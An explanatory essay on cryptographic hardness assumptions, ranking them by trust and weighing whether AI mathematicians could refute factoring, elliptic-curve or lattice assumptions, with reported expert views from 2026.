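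Researchers have used the assumption for several kinds of advanced encryption that they could not build from LWE. But a counterexample has to show that one distribution looks random and another does not. No challenger can check that the first one looks random, so the general assumption is not falsifiable in Naor's sense.

In 2025 Nico Döttling and four co-authors published simple counterexamples to the private-coin versions of evasive LWE, in which the attacker doesn't see the random choices behind P. Their attack cancels the secret and leaves only the noise eK, which is not fresh. Shweta Agrawal and co-authors also found counterexamples to some public-coin versions. These attacks use specially constructed matrices, so they don't automatically break schemes that relied on the assumption, and they don't affect ordinary LWE. But designers now have to say exactly which version they need.

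### How obfuscation gained better foundations

A construction can also move to better assumptions. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs. Its security is hard to test directly because the attacker submits two programs that must always give the same output, and a challenger might have to run them on every possible input to check this. The first candidate, in 2013, relied on new algebraic tools called multilinear maps, and researchers soon found attacks on many constructions of this type.

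In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built obfuscation from four assumptions, none of which mentions obfuscation:

- LWE is hard.
- The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard in both of the elliptic-curve groups that a certain kind of pairing uses.
- Linear equations over a large field are hard to solve when a small share of them contain errors of any size.
- A pseudorandom generator exists whose outputs are longer than its seeds by a polynomial factor, and each output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits.

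A later version does not need LWE. All the assumptions have Goldwasser and Kalai's form, although the proof requires them to hold even against subexponential attackers. All four assumptions are also less likely to be true together than any one of them is alone. If each independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 81%. A large quantum computer would break the pairing assumption.

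### A ranking as of December 2026

If one assumption implies another, the second is at least as likely to be true, which determines part of the order. Every other assumption in the table implies that some one-way function exists, so that assumption comes first. Unstructured LWE also ranks above its module version, at least if attackers can get as many equations as they like. Each Module-LWE sample of degree 256 supplies 256 related equations. Keeping one equation from each sample leaves ordinary LWE equations, so a fast method for LWE would also solve Module-LWE. An ML-KEM-768 key supplies only three samples, so this argument has little bearing on attacks on a single key.

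The most striking recent result against the top row is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of the new algorithms as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) for n variables. At n = 2,048, ignoring the constant, the exponent is slightly larger than n, so the formula shows no gain over trying every assignment. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which rules out only running times like 2^(n^0.99) and is still plausible.

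The order below the top row is mostly a judgement based on attacks, proofs and recommendations. The first four columns cover conventional computers, except where they mention quantum algorithms.

| Assumption, from most to least trusted | Grounds for trust | Strongest contrary result | Who disagrees | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-way function exists | Every other row implies it, and there are many unrelated candidates | Subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT | Donald Knuth, who suspects that P = NP | Many candidates have no known efficient attack |
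| Specific ciphers and hashes, such as AES and SHA-2 | Designers can avoid algebraic structure, and the full versions have resisted decades of attacks | A faster attack on 7 of AES's 10 rounds, and collisions in the older hashes MD5 and SHA-1 | Few cryptographers | Grover's search at most halves the exponent, so longer keys suffice |
| Unstructured LWE | Worst-case reductions, and no symmetry to exploit | Many small speedups, which made early key sizes inadequate | Bernstein, who stresses those speedups | Best known attacks take exponential time |
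| Factoring and prime-field elliptic curves | Four to five decades of failed attacks | The number field sieve for factoring; attacks on special classes of curves | Those who would rank elliptic curves above LWE | Shor's algorithm breaks both |
| Module lattices (ML-KEM, ML-DSA) | Years of public review, and no practical attack at the sizes in use | Slightly subexponential conventional attacks | Anthropic is more optimistic, Bernstein less | Quasi-polynomial algorithm for some versions, useless at current sizes |
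| Hidden Goppa structure (McEliece) | No full-size key publicly recovered since the 1978 parameters were replaced | Quasi-polynomial distinguisher, and key-recovery estimates of 2⁸⁹ to 2¹²⁸, according to Fernandez | The Classic McEliece team, which says security doesn't require keys to look random | No efficient quantum attack known, but the conventional attacks apply |
| Young structured problems | A few years of review | Breaks of SIKE and Rainbow, and the faster attack on HAWK | Designers of the surviving schemes | Intended to resist, but little studied |

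### Where the order is contested

The most debatable part of this ranking is the order of unstructured LWE and elliptic curves. Against conventional attacks alone, elliptic curves have the better record, because nobody has improved much on the square-root attack for well-chosen curves. Factoring has a weaker claim to trust, since attackers already have a subexponential method.

Supporters of lattice-based cryptography point to its worst-case reductions. Bernstein replies on the cr.yp.to blog that elliptic curves have a better one. As with other discrete logarithms, an attacker can turn any instance into a random one in the same group, so random instances are as hard as the worst case. For lattices, he writes, the most careful complete proof (by Joel Gärtner in 2023) requires a dimension above 10,000, whereas ML-KEM's largest is 1,024. He also treats such reductions as a warning, because attackers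 can exploit the structure that makes them possible.

The argument for ranking LWE above elliptic curves is that its general form has no symmetry for an attacker to use, and that Anthropic's models found no faster attack on it. If only conventional attacks are considered, this evidence is too new to outweigh the long record of elliptic curves, so there is good reason to rank elliptic curves higher.

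Experts also disagree about module lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the new quantum running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), where n is the degree, k the rank and poly(k) some polynomial in k, so increasing the rank may still help against the attack. Bernstein mentions a February 2026 paper that claims to save a few bits in conventional attacks on ML-KEM by exploiting ML-KEM's structure. According to The Block, Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA "two of the strongest public key algorithms available", while the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake prefers signatures that depend only on hash functions. Drake called the new attack's constants impractical but warned that large constants have tended to shrink.

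Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises current users of ML-KEM to change nothing for now, because a rushed replacement is more likely to expose their data. He adds that the result could affect FN-DSA, a planned signature standard based on a related lattice problem called NTRU. For data that must stay secret for decades, module lattices are a better choice than elliptic curves alone because Shor's algorithm would break the curves, even though module lattices rank lower in the table.

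The minority who doubt an assumption can be right. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Ryan Williams had long doubted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, while Paturi, who helped formulate it, was surprised by its refutation.

### Checkable challenges and AI attackers

Falsifiability matters more when the attacker is an AI system, because developers can train models on problems whose answers a program can check. For factoring, the program multiplies two random primes and rewards the model for finding them from the product. It can produce millions of these problems, at any size, without a human judge. For LWE, it can check whether a proposed secret leaves only small errors. A distinguisher gives a weaker signal, because the program needs tens of thousands of trials to tell a model that is right 51% of the time from one that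 guesses.

These rewards don't necessarily lead to better algorithms. A model trained to factor 200-bit numbers can earn every reward with the quadratic sieve, but on 2,048-bit numbers it will probably never earn a reward to learn from. Developers could instead reward formal proofs that an algorithm is correct and runs within a stated time. Lean can check such a proof even when the algorithm would be too slow to run. It could also check a refutation of a knowledge assumption, or of a worst-case hypothesis, for which no random challenge exists.

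Challenges also let outsiders test a claimed attack, and HAWK's designers provided HAWK-256 for this purpose (The Hacker News, 2026). A company with a fast conventional factoring method could prove it by publishing the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number, without revealing how it found them. If it kept both the factors and the method secret, the unsolved challenge would falsely reassure outsiders.

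## Whether a superhuman mathematician could refute an assumption

The argument that a superhuman mathematician could break public-key encryption has five premises:

1. No theorem rules out a fast algorithm for the underlying problem.
2. A fast algorithm exists.
3. It is short enough, and close enough to known mathematics, for someone to find.
4. AI systems search in ways that suit the task.
5. The algorithm is efficient at real key sizes.

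The first four are enough to refute a hardness assumption. An attacker who wants to read messages also needs the fifth.

### Whether a fast algorithm exists

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, so the first premise is true today. *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, an article by a consultant who helps companies prepare for quantum computers, wrongly suggests otherwise when it says that AI cannot defeat encryption without "overturning core results in computational theory". Those results are conjectures, as the article later admits. It also compares breaking RSA to proving P = NP, but a fast factoring algorithm could exist even if P ≠ NP. A superhuman mathematician could make the first premise false by proving that factoring is hard.

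The second premise is much less certain. If no fast classical algorithm for factoring exists, no amount of intelligence will find one, just as no mathematician can find two even numbers with an odd sum. One reply is that similar problems turned out to be easy. Elwyn Berlekamp found a fast way to factor polynomials over small finite fields in 1967, and Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász used it in 1982 to factor polynomials with rational coefficients in polynomial time. Shor's algorithm shows that integers also have structure that helps in factoring them, at least on a quantum computer.

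However, the finite-field methods depend on raising to the power q, which has no useful counterpart for integers. Nobody has found a way for an ordinary computer to exploit the structure behind Shor's algorithm. Well-informed people can therefore disagree widely about whether a fast algorithm exists.

### Whether anyone could find it

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that shows how an algorithm can exist and still be impractical to run. To factor N, a computer runs every possible program in parallel, giving each program of ℓ bits about a 2^(−ℓ) share of the time, and stops when one outputs a proper factor of N. If some program of ℓ bits factors n-bit numbers in t(n) steps, the search takes about 2^ℓ · t(n) steps. The multiplier 2^ℓ doesn't depend on n, so if a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists, Levin's search also runs in polynomial time.

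The multiplier makes Levin's search impractical. Suppose the shortest fast program is 1,000 bits long, about two lines of text, and takes n³ steps. It would factor a 2,048-bit number in 2³³ steps, but Levin's search would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many, or about 2¹⁰³³. An attacker who could run 2¹⁰⁰ steps would find the program this way only if it was at most 67 bits long, or about eight characters. To find a longer one, a mathematician would have to understand the problem well enough to skip almost all of the search.

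Recent results suggest that some famous problems had solutions close to known mathematics. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, outside mathematicians have checked its model's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anyone can use computation to check Claude Fable's three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. When OpenAI announced the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it had passed a Lean check but had not been independently reviewed. OpenAI also claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that this claim led to questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

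The Erdős disproof used existing tools in a new setting, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that belief in the conjecture had probably limited human progress. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told the magazine that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

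These examples may not carry over to cryptography. Cryptographers have rewarded attempts to refute the RSA assumption since 1977, so a belief that it is true has probably held them back less than similar beliefs did in the examples. The solved problems are also a biased sample, because any problem whose solution is far from known mathematics is still unsolved. Nobody knows whether factoring has a solution close to known mathematics. But several attacks on cryptosystems did use familiar tools, including the attacks on small-characteristic fields, McEliece and HAWK. An algorithm for just one family of problems would also be enough to break the systems that depend on it.

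### Whether AI systems search in the right way

The September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers gives three reasons to expect AI to be good at this search. Developers can easily check whether an attack recovers a key, so they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They can train each generation of models on slightly stronger versions of a cipher. They can also run many copies of a model, which will follow up every lead, including those researchers find too tedious.

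The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora made a similar case for mathematics in general a year earlier. He argued that AI has an advantage because it is tireless and can learn from answers that are verifiably true or false (reported in Harris, 2025, *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*).

*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* objects that ciphertext looks like random noise, so a neural network in training gets no sign that it is getting closer to the key. Networks trained this way have succeeded only on toy or weakened ciphers. The objection is a good reason not to expect a network to learn to read ciphertexts directly, but it doesn't apply to a system that writes proofs and programs, which studies the mathematics of the scheme. Claude Mythos Preview found its attack on HAWK this way.

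Practice on weakened versions is a more doubtful advantage, because it helps only if the ideas that solve one version also help with the next, harder one. Practice on small factoring problems, for example, would mostly teach methods that are already known.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering on 29 July 2026 that he finds models much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A thousand copies of a model could therefore produce more plausible claims than people can review, although a practical factoring algorithm would be easy to test.

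### Whether the algorithm would work at real key sizes

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis are useless at practical sizes, and so is Anthropic's quantum algorithm for lattices. The first fast factoring algorithm might be too. Ryan notes that the success of a lattice attack can depend on the rank and on the sizes of the modulus and the errors.

The history of primality testing suggests that the first version of an algorithm can be improved a lot. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first polynomial-time test that is always correct and depends on no unproven assumption. They proved a bound of about n¹² steps for an n-bit number, or 2¹³² steps for a 2,048-bit number. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later improved the test and reduced the bound to about n⁶, or 2⁶⁶ steps. But even the improved test is slower than older randomized ones,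 which programs still use.

### What better AI can change

Better AI makes it more likely that someone will find a fast factoring algorithm if one exists, but whether one exists is a mathematical fact that AI can't change.

For illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that a fast algorithm exists, and a 50% chance that it would be practical once found. If human researchers have a 5% chance of finding an existing algorithm in the next 20 years, the chance of a practical break is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.25%. A superhuman system with a 90% chance of finding it would raise this to 4.5%. Even a system certain to find any existing algorithm could not raise it above 5%.

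Discoveries by AI systems can still change the 10% estimate. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason to raise it slightly, because it suggests that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard.

### What experts expect

No published survey or forecasting question appears to give a probability for a polynomial-time classical algorithm for factoring, elliptic-curve logarithms or LWE. The nearest figure comes from William Gasarch's 2019 poll of computer scientists, in which 88% thought P ≠ NP. That poll predates AI systems that solve research problems, and P could differ from NP even if all three problems were easy.

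Several experts expect public-key encryption to be more vulnerable than ciphers. Green wrote in his July post that "there simply have not been enough human beings dedicated to analyzing these problems", even for RSA. He thought this was especially true of codes and lattices, and the hold-out attack on McEliece's code-based scheme appeared within weeks of the post. He expects ciphers to hold up better because their designers deliberately make them messy.

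Bruce Schneier drew the same distinction in a 2018 essay that AI Frontiers quotes. He described public-key cryptography as "all number theory, and potentially vulnerable to more mathematically inclined aliens". He could not imagine symmetric ciphers collapsing in the same way, because designers can easily make them more complex and lengthen their keys. The AI Frontiers commentary suggests that AI mathematicians could be those aliens. It says AI has "a real shot" at showing that every relevant public-key algorithm is breakable, which is a much bolder claim than that AI could refute one assumption.

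Scott Aaronson's statements in November 2026 were mostly about what AI companies had already found. On 25 November, he cited several reliable sources and wrote that he was almost certain the companies had a major cryptographic result but less confident about the rumoured factoring algorithm, according to ASCII's *AIが暗号技術を揺るがす発見？*. thezvi quotes his prediction that "some of those algorithms will break currently deployed cryptosystems". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that two days later he described an upcoming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis that would not endanger deployed systems. After Anthropic published its lattice papers, he told NPR that cryptography was in "a period of enormous volatility" and worried that technology would eventually exploit the weakness. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR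 that the findings were no reason to panic about systems such as banking.

On 1 December, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called Anthropic's findings "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* explains that he was particularly concerned about systems that compute on encrypted data, since the efficient ones depend on structured lattices. He wants alternatives "at least as a backup", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), and suggests hiding a program's logic gates inside an object of about a gigabyte. But such methods would depend on assumptions that researchers have studied much less than LWE. Aaronson had already warned in 2024, in *That IACR preprint*, that few good candidates for post-quantum public-key encryption would remain if lattice-based encryption were broken.

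*Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption* expresses the most confidence that the core problems will hold. It says AI "cannot overcome the hardness assumptions" without an algorithmic revolution, but that is the kind of discovery in dispute. It also says AI had produced no new algorithms in this area, which is no longer true because the article predates the HAWK attack.

### What nobody has published

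As of early December 2026, nobody has published a polynomial-time classical algorithm for factoring, for logarithms on standard elliptic curves, or for LWE in the forms that cryptography uses. On 4 December a rumour spread that someone had proved P = BQP, meaning that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can. Given Shor's algorithm, such a proof would imply fast classical algorithms for factoring and elliptic-curve logarithms. Mark Chen of OpenAI denied the rumour, according to thezvi, who attributes it to an internet troll.

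Outsiders can't rule out that an unpublished algorithm prompted the US agencies' warning of 2 December. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company "were briefed on something" and called it "a big deal", according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. A day later, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. They may have known of a new weakness in the curve, but the threat from quantum computers was already enough reason to move.

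Some indirect evidence suggests that the secret is not a fast factoring algorithm. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA's guidance still suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. An algorithm that factored an n-bit number in n⁵ steps would take only about 7.6 times as long for a 3,072-bit key as for a 2,048-bit one. The NSA's advice would make little sense if it knew of such an algorithm and the algorithm was practical at 2,048 bits.

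### How AI could strengthen the assumptions

Vaikuntanathan argues that people with the best AI models should try to break cryptography, because only such attempts can make it more trustworthy. A failed attempt is stronger evidence for an assumption when the system was likely to find an algorithm if one existed. In the illustration above, a failed search by the system with a 90% chance of finding an existing algorithm would lower the chance that one exists from 10% to about 1.1%.

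The failures that CIRG wants companies to report would be easier to interpret if developers also tested their models on attacks published after the models' training data ends. For instance, they could give the McEliece scheme to a model trained on data up to July 2026 and see whether it finds the attack published after that date. If a model rediscovered many such attacks, its failure to refute an assumption would be stronger evidence that the assumption holds.

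AI can also help prove new reductions, as with the three Anthropic papers that support unstructured lattices. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever in August 2026, Chris Peikert discussed AI-assisted hardness proofs for lattice problems, including one for the problem of finding the lattice point closest to a given point. He called that proof purely a result in complexity theory, because cryptography uses approximation factors outside the range it covers. As with GapSVP, a proof of NP-hardness is very unlikely to extend to a factor of √n.

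A reduction from factoring to LWE would be more useful, because anyone who solved LWE could then factor. The long record of failed attacks on RSA would then also be evidence that LWE is hard for conventional computers, though not for quantum computers, for which factoring is already easy. A tighter version of Regev's reduction could help at the key sizes used in practice, where the present one guarantees almost nothing.

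Green thinks the timing is good, because organisations are already replacing their public-key systems and can drop weak candidates before adopting them. AI Frontiers is less optimistic, citing NIST's estimate that new algorithms have taken 10 to 20 years to integrate. If AI finds flaws in individual schemes faster than organisations can replace them, public-key encryption could become unusable in practice even if the underlying problems are hard.
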